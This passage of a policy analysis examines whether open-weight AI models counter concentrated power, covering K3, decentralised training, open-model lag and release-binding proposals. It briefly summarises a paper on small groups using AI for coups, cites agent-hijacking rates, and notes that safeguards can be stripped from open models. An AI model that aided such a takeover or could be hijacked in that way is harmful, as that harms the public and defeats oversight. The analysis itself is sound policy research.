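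Much of what happened with K3 supports them. Almost nobody can run the model alone, and Moonshot needs American clouds to reach most business customers. The software that makes K3 run well also partly fits their description. Moonshot published fast code for one part of the model, vLLM's developers adapted it, and an independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, rewrote it for an older Nvidia chip. Within a day, vLLM's team had tested his version on Nvidia's newest systems and added it to their program. This work benefits Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, as well as everyone who runs K3.

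But K3 also suggests that openness can shift power to newcomers. Moonshot was founded in 2023. According to Interconnected, its first model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish later ones, and almost nobody in the United States had heard of it until programmers found its open models useful. By August 2026 it was bargaining with three of the world's largest companies over a share of their revenue. It gained this leverage partly by restricting the licence, which suggests that fully open weights would have given users more freedom but Moonshot less leverage.

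### A hundred times as many copies

Open weights might even help the strongest actor most. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running it takes chips. If everyone has the same weights, an actor with a hundred times as many chips as its rivals can run a hundred times as many copies.

Whether they do depends partly on who would have had a comparable model without the open release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cloud company has 10,000 chips, a smaller developer has 1,500 and a hospital group has eight. Training a good model takes 1,000 chips for a year. If nobody publishes one, each has to train its own, and the hospital group has too few chips to do so.

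| Owner | Chips left to run a model if each trains its own | Chips available to run a model if someone publishes one |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Smaller developer | 500 | 1,500 |
| Hospital group | none, since it has no model | 8 |

Here free weights narrow the cloud company's lead over the developer from eighteen times as many chips to less than seven times. The cloud company gains 1,000 chips and the hospital group only eight, but the hospital group had nothing before, while the cloud company already had a model.

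The result reverses if the smaller developer starts with the better model. Suppose its model does twice as much useful work per chip as the cloud company's. While it keeps the weights private, its 1,500 chips do the work of 3,000, against the cloud company's 10,000. If it publishes the weights, the cloud company's chips do the work of 20,000, and the cloud company's lead doubles from 3.3 times to 6.7 times. Moonshot was in a similar position in July, with a strong model and too few chips, which makes its restrictions on hosts easier to understand.

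An actor's advantage is roughly its advantage in chips multiplied by its advantage in model quality. Open weights can reduce the advantage in model quality to one, if the open model is as good as the best closed one, but they don't change how many chips each actor has. A government with a hundred times its opponents' computing power and a model twice as good has an advantage of two hundred to one. An open model as good as the government's would cut that to a hundred to one.

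How much the extra copies help depends on the task. Suppose each copy of a model has a 1% chance per day of finding a particular flaw in a bank's software. One copy would then find it on a given day with a probability of 1%, and a hundred independent copies with a probability of

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If a single copy had a 50% chance of finding the flaw, a hundred copies would almost certainly find it, but that only doubles the chance. Extra copies therefore help most with hard searches, including much of hacking and scientific research, and very little with routine work such as transcription.

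Defenders of open release can reply that it should be compared with a world where only the dominant actor has the model. That is a fair reply for a newspaper or a small state that would otherwise have nothing, and the example supports it. But the example does not show that open release protects them adequately, since an opponent can keep a hundredfold advantage for as long as the weights survive.

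### What bond prices suggest

Investors have some reason to care whether open models spread the gains from AI. Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, looked for signs of this in the bond market. A bond's yield is the return an investor gets by buying it. In theory, long-term yields should rise when people expect to be much richer in future or not to be alive, because they then have less reason to save. An earlier study by Andrews and Farboodi found that US yields fell around the release of leading models, nearly all of which were closed.

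Björkegren added open-weight models, bringing the total to 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open. He measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Long-term US government yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open one. Across all releases, the change was close to zero. Corporate bond yields moved similarly.

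The type of licence predicted the movement better than anything else he tried. He found no meaningful difference by how good a model was, how close it was to the frontier, or, among open models, whether it came from China. One explanation is that investors expect open models to spread through the economy or distribute the gains differently. Another is that companies borrow more to build their own computing facilities when they can run models themselves.

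The results could also be a coincidence. The method assumes that release dates are unrelated to anything else that moves bond yields, and the rise around open releases was harder to distinguish from the general trend than the fall around closed ones. The 47 windows of 31 trading days add up to about twice the number of trading days in the period, so many of them overlap. Björkegren's main calculation accounts for the overlap by assuming that the effects of different releases add up. Even if investors see open and closed models differently, their bond purchases do not show who they think will hold the power.

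### Price, privacy and independence

People who run open models themselves give reasons that have little to do with the balance of power. Lee and colleagues studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models on one's own hardware. They collected about 52,500 posts and 732,000 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, and used software to group the posts into 56 topics. They then analysed heavily discussed posts from 23 relevant topics in detail. They give the final sample as 134 posts in one place and 124 in another. One researcher coded all the posts and discussed the coding regularly with the rest of the team.

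Members disagreed about what counts as open. Some insisted on strict rules, such as publishing the training data or using a recognised open-source licence, while pragmatists accepted anything useful, including weights alone. Members chose open models for reasons such as reliability, privacy, avoiding a company's censorship, and the chance to experiment. Complicated software put people off, as did closed models' better performance in some areas, such as handling many languages.

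These users' wish for reliability is close to the argument for permanence, since they did not want a company to change or withdraw a model they relied on. But the study covers enthusiasts and over-represents lively threads, so it doesn't show how many people need this protection. It also excludes posts about specific consumer hardware to reduce noise, which probably removed some of the best evidence on what members could afford to run. The data end eighteen months before K3.

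For these users, privacy is a strong reply to Widder, Whittaker and West. Someone who runs a small model at home does not send medical questions or client files to anyone, whatever share of the world's chips Microsoft owns. The benefit is weaker with K3. A company that uses a host keeps its data from Moonshot only if the host's agreement with Moonshot allows that, and data access was among the unresolved issues in the talks with the American clouds. A company that rents its own server avoids this problem but still has to trust the cloud provider.

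Price competition can lower costs, but the criticism is mostly about control. Customers may pay 80% less for an open model while the same few companies supply the chips and data centres. Lower prices still reduce a dominant model company's revenue, which limits one kind of power. But cheaper models may also increase demand for computing power, and so the income of the companies that own it.

Independence depends most on who owns the hardware. A university with eight B300 chips in its own building could run K3 for years, whatever Moonshot, Amazon or the Commerce Department decided. Lee and colleagues recommend that developers make new models work with the community's software from the first day, so that volunteers can spend their time on improvements instead of repairs. Moonshot largely did this with K3, which vLLM and SGLang supported at launch. But the two projects' published instructions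 start at eight data-centre chips, which few of the forum's members are likely to own.

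## Decentralised training runs: building a successor without a frontier data centre

Open models go out of date, no matter how many people keep copies of them. If Moonshot, Meta and the other large developers stopped publishing weights, anyone who wanted a better open model would have to improve the last one or train a new one. A few groups already train models by pooling computers over the internet, so no participant needs a large data centre. Their methods work, but the largest well-documented model they have finished is about as good as one Meta published in 2023.

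### The compute gap

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight per token of training text. The table's figures for Llama 3.1 and Covenant-72B come from this rule. The INTELLECT-1 figure comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), and the rest are Epoch AI estimates.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's compute |
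|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | closed | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1/8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | open | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1/13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | open | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1/50 |
| Covenant-72B (trained over the internet) | March 2026 | open | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/1,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 (trained over the internet) | November 2024 | open | 6 × 10^22 | 1/8,000 |

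Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, because the companies don't publish their own. Compute is also only a rough guide to quality. GPT-5 took about an eighth as much compute as Grok 4 but scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number.

The final training run is only part of the cost, since developers use most of their computing power on experiments to work out what to train. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese open developers MiniMax and Z.AI did together. A volunteer group that wanted to replace Z.AI would need to pay for similar experiments, including the failed ones, as well as the final run, or find someone who publishes the lessons from theirs.

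### Training over ordinary internet links

During training, each group of chips takes a share of the text and works out how every weight should change to improve the model's predictions. The groups average their changes and move on to the next batch of text. Each update contains one number for every weight, so it is as large as the model. Chips in a data centre can exchange updates quickly over special cables, but a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second.

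Epoch AI works out what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights. Sending one update and receiving the average back would take about eight days. Training takes about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

Participants can greatly reduce this by exchanging updates less often. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues described DiLoCo, a method in which each participant trains its own copy of the model on many batches, then sends the total change. They found that participants could go up to 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which would cut the 5,000 years to ten.

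Participants can also compress what they send. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 32 cuts the ten years to about 15 months, and sending only the largest quarter of the changes cuts that to about four months. Each participant records what it left out and adds it to later updates, so most of the information eventually gets through. Participants can also send one part of the update while training continues on the rest, so the chips spend less time waiting.

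Nobody has shown that all these savings can be combined on a model of that size. A home computer could not hold 671 billion weights, so in practice most participants are small companies or individuals with data-centre servers and much faster connections. Each saving also lowers the model's quality somewhat. With DiLoCo, going from one participant to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If the loss kept growing at the same rate, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

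Another approach splits the model so that each participant holds only a few of its layers and passes intermediate results to the next participant. This lets people with small graphics cards join, and it suits large models because widening a model increases computation faster than it increases traffic between layers. Pluralis Research, a start-up, has trained models of about 8 billion weights this way. But Pluralis wants to ensure that no participant ever gets the whole model. If it succeeds, its models will have many owners but nobody will be able to download them, so they would not provide the insurance that open weights are meant to offer.

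### What the internet runs have produced

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, in late 2024. Thirty contributors supplied servers on three continents, and up to fourteen ran at a time. In each cycle, the servers trained separately for about 38 minutes and then exchanged updates for seven, so their chips were training about 84% of the time.

Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on the ECI, level with a small Alibaba programming model from the same period that used similar compute. So training over the internet seems to have reduced quality only slightly. But OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 129 in the month INTELLECT-1 was released, and the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, released sixteen months earlier, scored 105.

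INTELLECT-2 followed in May 2025 and used a much easier method. Prime Intellect took QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and improved it by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the good ones. Generating attempts takes most of the computing power, and participants can do it with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so slow connections matter less. More than 800 machines took part. The gains were modest, and INTELLECT-2 scored within a few points of QwQ-32B on most of the tests Prime Intellect published.

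For INTELLECT-3, later that year, Prime Intellect used a single data centre and started from a Z.AI model. Both projects depended on a Chinese company paying for the expensive part of the training and publishing the result. They show that holders of open weights can keep improving a model after its developer has lost interest, which is a benefit of permanence, but not that the holders could have made the original.

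Covenant-72B, finished in March 2026, was a new model with 72 billion weights. Anyone could join the training run, and a cryptocurrency scheme paid participants for useful updates and gave the organisers a way to reject bad ones. Roughly twenty groups took part at a time, each with a server of about eight data-centre chips. The developers reported that the model did slightly better than the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on a standard test of academic knowledge. That version came out 32 months before Covenant-72B and scores 113 on the ECI. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published two months before Covenant-72B, scores 148.

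Covenant-72B confirms one of Epoch AI's predictions. Before the run ended, Epoch AI calculated that better compression should allow a model about eight times as large as INTELLECT-1. It also calculated that such a model should get 64 times as much compute, because it has more weights and needs more text. Covenant-72B is seven times as large as INTELLECT-1 but got only eight times the compute, because its developers trained it on about the same amount of text. The internet links could apparently handle the larger model, but the developers did not have enough chips to train it fully.

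Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's AI data centre near Atlanta could do about 3 × 10^20 useful FLOP per second. At that speed, it could do all the arithmetic used to train Covenant-72B in under half an hour.

### How far the method could grow

Decentralised training has grown very fast because it started from almost nothing. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the two would meet around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, and uses two older networks to estimate how large a decentralised training network could become.

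Folding@home simulates proteins on volunteers' computers. At its peak it reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined at the time. A network of that size could do a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is roughly what GPT-4 took in 2023 and about twice the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Bitcoin is much larger, because it pays people to take part. Its computers and buildings are worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre of around one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the size of Grok 4's.

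Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow 50 to 5,000 times larger over three to six years, but will probably not catch up with the frontier this decade. Funding looks like the main obstacle. Bitcoin miners get a coin they can sell, but it isn't obvious who would pay $30 billion for a model that everyone can then download for free. Covenant's scheme tries to solve this problem, though so far on a small scale.

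The same methods also help the largest companies, so improving them need not narrow the gap between those companies and community projects. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from training by a large cloud company across several of its own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could split a ten-gigawatt run among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Google DeepMind and Meta have done much of the research on these methods.

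Decentralised runs are harder for a government to stop than company releases. China can require Moonshot to get a licence, and the United States can write to Anthropic, but a run with hundreds of participants in many countries has no obvious person to contact. This advantage would matter if governments were the reason companies had stopped publishing. It is weaker while each participant needs a data-centre server, because cloud companies rent out many of those servers and know who their customers are.

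### How far behind open models are

Open models from companies are far closer to the frontier. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much earlier the best open model available would have matched the best closed one. The average was four months, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025.

The four-month figure depends on what counts as catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, and Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was clearly better. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. So at the pace of OpenAI's releases, an open model that trails by "four months" is missing about eight months of progress. The American government's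 testers at CAISI also put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

Other measurements mostly fall between these figures:

- On hacking tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It had measured six to ten months through most of 2025.
- In October, Epoch AI put the best open model six to seven months behind on hacking, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
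- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

These estimates of the gap may all be too low. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests. It also notes that the outside companies hosting open models for private tests may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. All these measurements also leave out any models that the leading companies keep to themselves, because outsiders can't test them.

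On some tasks, a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best score on a test of judging photos of IKEA furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, while open models trailed by about seven months. The hacking tests show that a gap can also reopen quickly. AISI had matched GLM-5.2 to closed models from before April 2026, when two closed models made some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded. In July, UK AISI / CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

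A lagging model can still be very capable. In October Epoch AI reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 could study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth.

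### What keeps the lag small

Companies paid for all the open models in these measurements. Epoch AI considers three possible reasons why these companies stayed only a few months behind the frontier developers with a tenth of the compute.

Companies with less compute might invent better methods. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much, because inventing them also takes large experiments, and the richest companies can hire the best researchers.

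Decentralised projects might copy the leaders' ideas. After OpenAI showed in 2024 that a model could learn to reason at length before answering, several other developers did the same within months, some with far less compute. But the leaders can copy too, and more easily when their rivals publish everything.

Or they might train on the leaders' outputs, a method called distillation. DeepSeek has published smaller models trained on the outputs of its own model R1. One with 7 billion weights scored 93% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 97% for R1, which uses 37 billion weights for each token. On graduate-level science questions, the smaller model scored only 49%, against R1's 72%. The training used only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output. At the $15 per million tokens that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3, that much text would cost $60,000.

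Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer match a stronger model with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Distillation is therefore the best of the three explanations, but the leading companies can make it less effective at any time by limiting access or hiding the model's reasoning. The Business Times reports that Anthropic said in September it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot says that K3's gains came from changes to the model's design.

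Autumn 2026 gave a first indication of what happens when this help gets scarcer. Z.AI missed its November target for its flagship GLM-5.5, partly because of better defences against distillation. New American limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027, according to a person familiar with the matter. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two measures to work at different speeds, with anti-distillation measures slowing the frequent updates to existing models and limits on computing power threatening the large training runs behind new ones.

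Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, but gives no source for the estimate. The evidence so far is mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days would be short by the standards of the past two years, but the model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index in late November, against 65 for Anthropic's newest public model.

American open models offer some protection against a Chinese slowdown. Amazon's and Meta's are independent of Beijing and of rented chips in Malaysia, but still depend on the two companies.

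If all these companies stopped publishing their models, the open lag would start at about four months and grow by almost a month every month. After two years it would be up to 28 months, about the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Volunteers and small companies could slow this by improving the last open models. Z.AI's GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion weights, is an encouraging example, since Z.AI says it matches models three or four times as large. But Z.AI has paid researchers and a great deal of hardware. Distillation would help volunteers only up to the level of the strongest model they could still query, though they could at least keep using open models as teachers, since nobody can switch those off.

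A decentralised network could eventually train a real successor. If the compute used in decentralised training runs grew twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B's level, it would pass DeepSeek V4 Pro's in about a year. DeepSeek V4 Pro would already be old by then, and training a better model would probably take another year or more.

### How long an exclusive lead would have to last

A hospital can live with a lag of several months. Whether that lag is acceptable to someone worried about entrenched control depends on what the leader could do in that time. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a few executives or officials might use AI to seize a country. Past plotters needed soldiers and civil servants, any of whom could refuse or warn others, but AI systems could replace those people. One danger, according to the paper, is that a small group gets exclusive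 access to AI that is better than human experts at hacking, strategy and designing weapons. The paper recommends sharing such capabilities among several independent parties, which a company can do by contract without publishing any weights.

How long the group would need depends on its method. Hacking an army's existing drones and other autonomous weapons might take days, so four months of exclusive access would be ample, but this works only where armies rely heavily on such weapons. Building its own weapons would require factories and probably take more than a year. Open models would give its opponents comparable AI long before the weapons were ready, though not factories. A sitting president might not need a lead at all. He could use the same open model as everybody else, on far more chips, to monitor his opponents and replace uncooperative officials over several years.

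A short lag therefore protects best against a group that needs exclusive access for several months to a few years. Even a fairly long monopoly may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it could not dictate to the Soviet Union, partly because it had few bombs at first.

AI could differ from the bomb because a lead in AI may help the leader pull further ahead. Once AI systems can do most AI research, the company with the best systems and the most chips improves faster than its rivals. Epoch AI thinks the gains from using AI in AI research are "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" so far, but expects that to change in the next few years. It says these gains could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

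Suppose open developers take four months to match what the leader has today. If the leader's research runs three times as fast during those months, the leader will have made a year's progress at the old rate. The table gives the gap in months of progress at the old rate.

| Speed of the leader's research | Open models reach it after 4 months | Open models reach it after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 4 | 7 |
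| 1.5 times faster | 6 | 10.5 |
| 3 times faster | 12 | 21 |
| 10 times faster | 40 | 70 |

The calculation may be too pessimistic, because good ideas get harder to find and experiments still need chips and time, so a tenfold speed-up might not last long. It may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that open developers keep catching up as fast as before. A company whose AI does its research has less need to sell access to its best model, and if it keeps that model private, outsiders can't distil it or measure how far behind they are.

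A speed-up of 1.5 times is also roughly the point at which Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful overall. So the case for publishing weights to prevent monopoly would be strongest at about the same time as the case against publishing them.

Other closed developers would probably be a more immediate check on a monopoly than open weights. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had stronger models than any Chinese developer, according to Tom's Hardware. Open models would matter most if that competition failed, for example if a government merged the leading companies or took control of them.

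Decentralised training would be slow to help against a leading developer whose research had sped up. A volunteer network as large as Folding@home would need 100 days for a training run the size of GPT-4's. In that time, a leader doing research at ten times the normal speed would make nearly three years of normal progress.

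## Scheduled releases and public compute: proposals to make openness binding

Volunteers can't yet train competitive new models on their own, so a steady supply of open models depends on wealthy funders. The companies that pay for them now can stop at any time. Some proposals would bind these companies by statute or contract to keep releasing models. Others would have governments pay for the models, or for the wider access to computing power that the July 2026 letter requested.

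### An antitrust exemption in exchange for weights

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026 by the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposes a trade between the leading American developers and the public. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and American courts can award the victims of an illegal agreement three times their losses. The developers are asking Congress for a safe harbour from this liability so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, companies that claim the safe harbour would promise regular open releases that others can plan around. Each model would have to be capable and pass an independent risk check before release.

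The trade works only if the developers value the protection, and some evidence suggests that they do. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern at the leading laboratories that cooperation could attract antitrust scrutiny, and cites Anthropic's request for official guidance on safety coordination. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025 but used only public ones, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased models would worry regulators. Agreements to pool computing power, or to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold, would go much further than these evaluations.

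The Manhattan Institute criticizes American open releases as voluntary one-offs, which means nobody can plan around the next one. It considers this a main reason developers choose Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, against 36.5% for American models. It also cites CAISI's finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average twelve times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on GPT-5 or Opus 4. Openness was not the cause, since OpenAI's open gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same study.

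### How old a released model may be

The published models would have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to release, and no threat to their makers' intellectual property. The Manhattan Institute believes that some models would meet all these requirements but concedes that there may be few of them.

Estimates of how far Chinese open models lag behind American models suggest how long an American company could wait to publish its flagship and still offer the best open model. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, which would allow a delay of up to eight months after launch. Epoch AI's average lag of four months would allow only four. A company that replaces its flagship every few months might accept that schedule. A company whose model stayed ahead of everyone else's for a year would be giving away a product it was still selling, and rivals could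 distil the downloaded model without the account limits that apply to a hosted one.

If cooperation against distillation works, Chinese developers will fall further behind, and American companies required only to publish something better than the Chinese models could release older ones. If the Chinese lag grew from six months to eighteen, for example, the companies could release models almost eighteen months old, and people who rely on open weights would be further from the frontier than before the deal. That might suit a government competing with China, but it would weaken the safeguard against a domestic monopoly. A schedule meant to prevent monopoly would need to set a maximum age for released models or tie their quality to the company's own best product.

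The rules would also need to cover licences. Otherwise, a company could meet the schedule with terms like those of Muse Spark Open, which require larger hosts to reach an agreement with Meta. The Manhattan Institute reports that 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion weights carry the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

### When a model fails its evaluation

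As models get more capable, more of them will probably fail evaluators' tests. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* notes that users can sometimes remove an open model's safeguards in minutes, so evaluators would have to test each model without them. Claude Fable 5 would probably have failed such a test in June, since without its classifiers it is much the same as the restricted Mythos 5.

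If a failed test excuses a company from publishing a model, the company keeps its antitrust protection and the public gets nothing. The company would have little reason to make its models pass, and within a few years it might not have to release any. If the company instead loses its protection when a model fails, it has a reason to pressure the evaluators.

A better rule might require the company to publish the strongest version that passes, such as a smaller model or one with weakened hacking ability, like Tencent's Hy4. Users would still get a successor, although it would lack some abilities that defenders want.

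The choice of evaluator matters too. CAISI has the experience, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose letter led to the shutdown of Fable 5. If CAISI decided which models passed, the department would have a say over every scheduled release.

### Enforcement and the cost of leaving

The safe harbour would need an act of Congress, because federal agencies can promise not to sue but cannot stop state governments or private firms from suing. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would be natural enforcers, since they could sue a company that lost its protection. But this threat works only while the company wants to keep cooperating with its rivals. A company could spend two years learning how the others detect distillation and then stop cooperating just before it had to publish its best model.

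The following invented figures, in millions of dollars a year, show when leaving would pay.

| | Several close rivals | One company far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Value of protected cooperation to the company | 300 | 100 |
| Sales the company loses by publishing its models | 200 | 2,000 |
| Gain or loss from staying in the scheme | +100 | −1,900 |

The company does better by staying in when it has close rivals. Once it is far ahead, it has less to learn from the others, and even its older models are good enough to take sales from its newest. It would then save $1.9 billion a year by leaving, so only a penalty larger than that would keep it in. The exemption alone therefore binds companies best while competition is healthy and fails when one company is close to a monopoly.

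Congress could deter companies from leaving by withdrawing the protection retrospectively, which would expose a company that left to lawsuits over its past cooperation. That would make the commitment much harder to abandon than a statement like Zuckerberg's "generation after generation". But few companies would join on those terms unless they trusted the government to judge breaches fairly.

The exemption could also strengthen the companies whose power open weights are supposed to limit. If they jointly decided which customers to cut off for suspected distillation, they might shut out American start-ups as well as Chinese laboratories. A common release schedule could become an agreement to delay all their open models by the same amount.

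### Escrow

Software escrow is an older way of protecting customers of business software if their supplier fails. The supplier deposits its source code with an independent agent, who gives it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, typically the supplier's bankruptcy or failure to maintain the product. The customer may use the code to keep its own system running, but usually may not publish it.

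Weights would suit this arrangement fairly well because an agent can check them by running the model, whereas a source code deposit can turn out to be incomplete or out of date. The customer would still need hardware or a host, and the developer would worry about leaks, since one careless agent could make a closed model public permanently.

Escrow might not have helped Fable 5's foreign customers in June. An American escrow agent would have needed the same export licence as Anthropic to hand the weights to a Canadian firm during the suspension. The Commerce Department would have found it harder to stop an agent who already held a copy in Canada.

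Ordinary escrow protects only the version on deposit, but an agreement over Qt, a toolkit for building graphical interfaces, also covers future releases. KDE, a volunteer project that makes a desktop for Linux, depended on Qt and worried that its owner, the Norwegian company Trolltech, might stop offering a free version. In 1998 KDE and Trolltech set up a foundation that may publish Qt under a very permissive licence if Qt's owner goes twelve months without a free release. If the foundation did this, the owner would lose much of its income from businesses that pay to avoid the conditions of the free licence.

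The agreement survived Trolltech's sale to Nokia and Nokia's later sale of Qt. In 2021 Qt's owner began restricting some updates of an older version to paying customers, but published them as free software about a year later. Because the owner released the updates despite a commercial reason to withhold them, the case is better evidence that a release schedule can bind a company than the record of OpenAI or Meta. It also suggests that a company will use most of the delay its contract allows.

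A foundation could hold the weights of each closed flagship on similar terms and publish them on a set date, unless the model had failed its evaluation. The dominant company in the table would then have to break a contract, and probably win in court, to keep a deposited model closed, but it could still stop depositing new ones. The foundation's threat to publish would be less credible if the deposited model was dangerous, because a responsible foundation would not release it.

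KDE's volunteers could also continue developing Qt from the last published code, but people who receive old weights would need a new training run. A government could forbid the foundation to publish the weights, since export controls can apply to unpublished weights.

### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Congress has considered a milder measure, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which reached the House on 27 August 2026 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities*). A subcommittee approved it on 1 September (Dress and Whitford, 2026, *US House panel advances bills on AI, supply chains, corporate duty restrictions*).

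Gabe Evans, the Republican sponsor of the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, describes its terms in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The Commerce Department would identify what keeps people from using American open models, work with companies and start-ups, and develop policies to support adoption. It would also assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries and publish comparisons of those models with American open models on cost, capabilities, performance and use.

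All these duties fall on the department. Evans doesn't mention any requirement that companies publish models or any funding to train them. A law is harder to break than a company's promise, but this one would not guarantee users a successor model.

The bill also faces political opposition. At the subcommittee's meeting, Frank Pallone, the full committee's senior Democrat, said he could not support two partisan bills on AI and quantum technology in their current form. In *Pallone Opening Remarks at Subcommittee Markup of 12 Bills* (2026), he objects to their vague language and to the "open-ended authority" they would give Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who had signed the Fable letter. He did not name the AI bill, but House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026) lists only one bill on AI.

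After the subcommittee's vote, the bill still needed approval from the full committee, the House and the Senate. The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats take control on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Bills not enacted by then lapse, and the next version would have to get past a committee that Pallone's party controls.

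### Apertus, a publicly funded model

Governments can also pay for open models. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre published Apertus, a language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on Alps, a state-funded supercomputer, using 15 trillion tokens of text in more than a thousand languages.

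Apertus is more open than the company models in the earlier cases. Its makers released the weights under Apache 2.0 and published the training code, the methods for assembling the data, and intermediate versions of the model. They also left out of the training data any web pages whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away. A bank or public hospital can therefore use Apertus with fewer legal worries than it would have with most models. Compressed to four bits per weight, the larger version takes up about 35 gigabytes, so two good consumer graphics cards can run it.

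The larger version of Apertus took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by the rule of six FLOP per weight per token. That is thirteen times as much as Covenant-72B. Its makers' own tests put it roughly level with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which was then fourteen months old. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out seven months after Apertus and was far stronger, though by Epoch AI's estimate it took only about one and a half times the compute. This suggests that Apertus was held back more by a lack of experiments, experience and further training after the main run than by a lack of chips.

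The programme behind Apertus has access to more than 20 million chip-hours a year on Alps, and the board that oversees the federal universities is funding it from 2025 to 2028. If each chip performs 3.5 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, a year's allocation comes to

20,000,000 × 3,600 × 3.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

That would cover four training runs the size of Apertus if nobody used the machine for experiments or other projects, but it is only a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4. If frontier runs keep growing about fivefold a year, a fixed allocation will shrink relative to them at the same rate. To keep up, a public programme has to keep buying computers as well as paying researchers.

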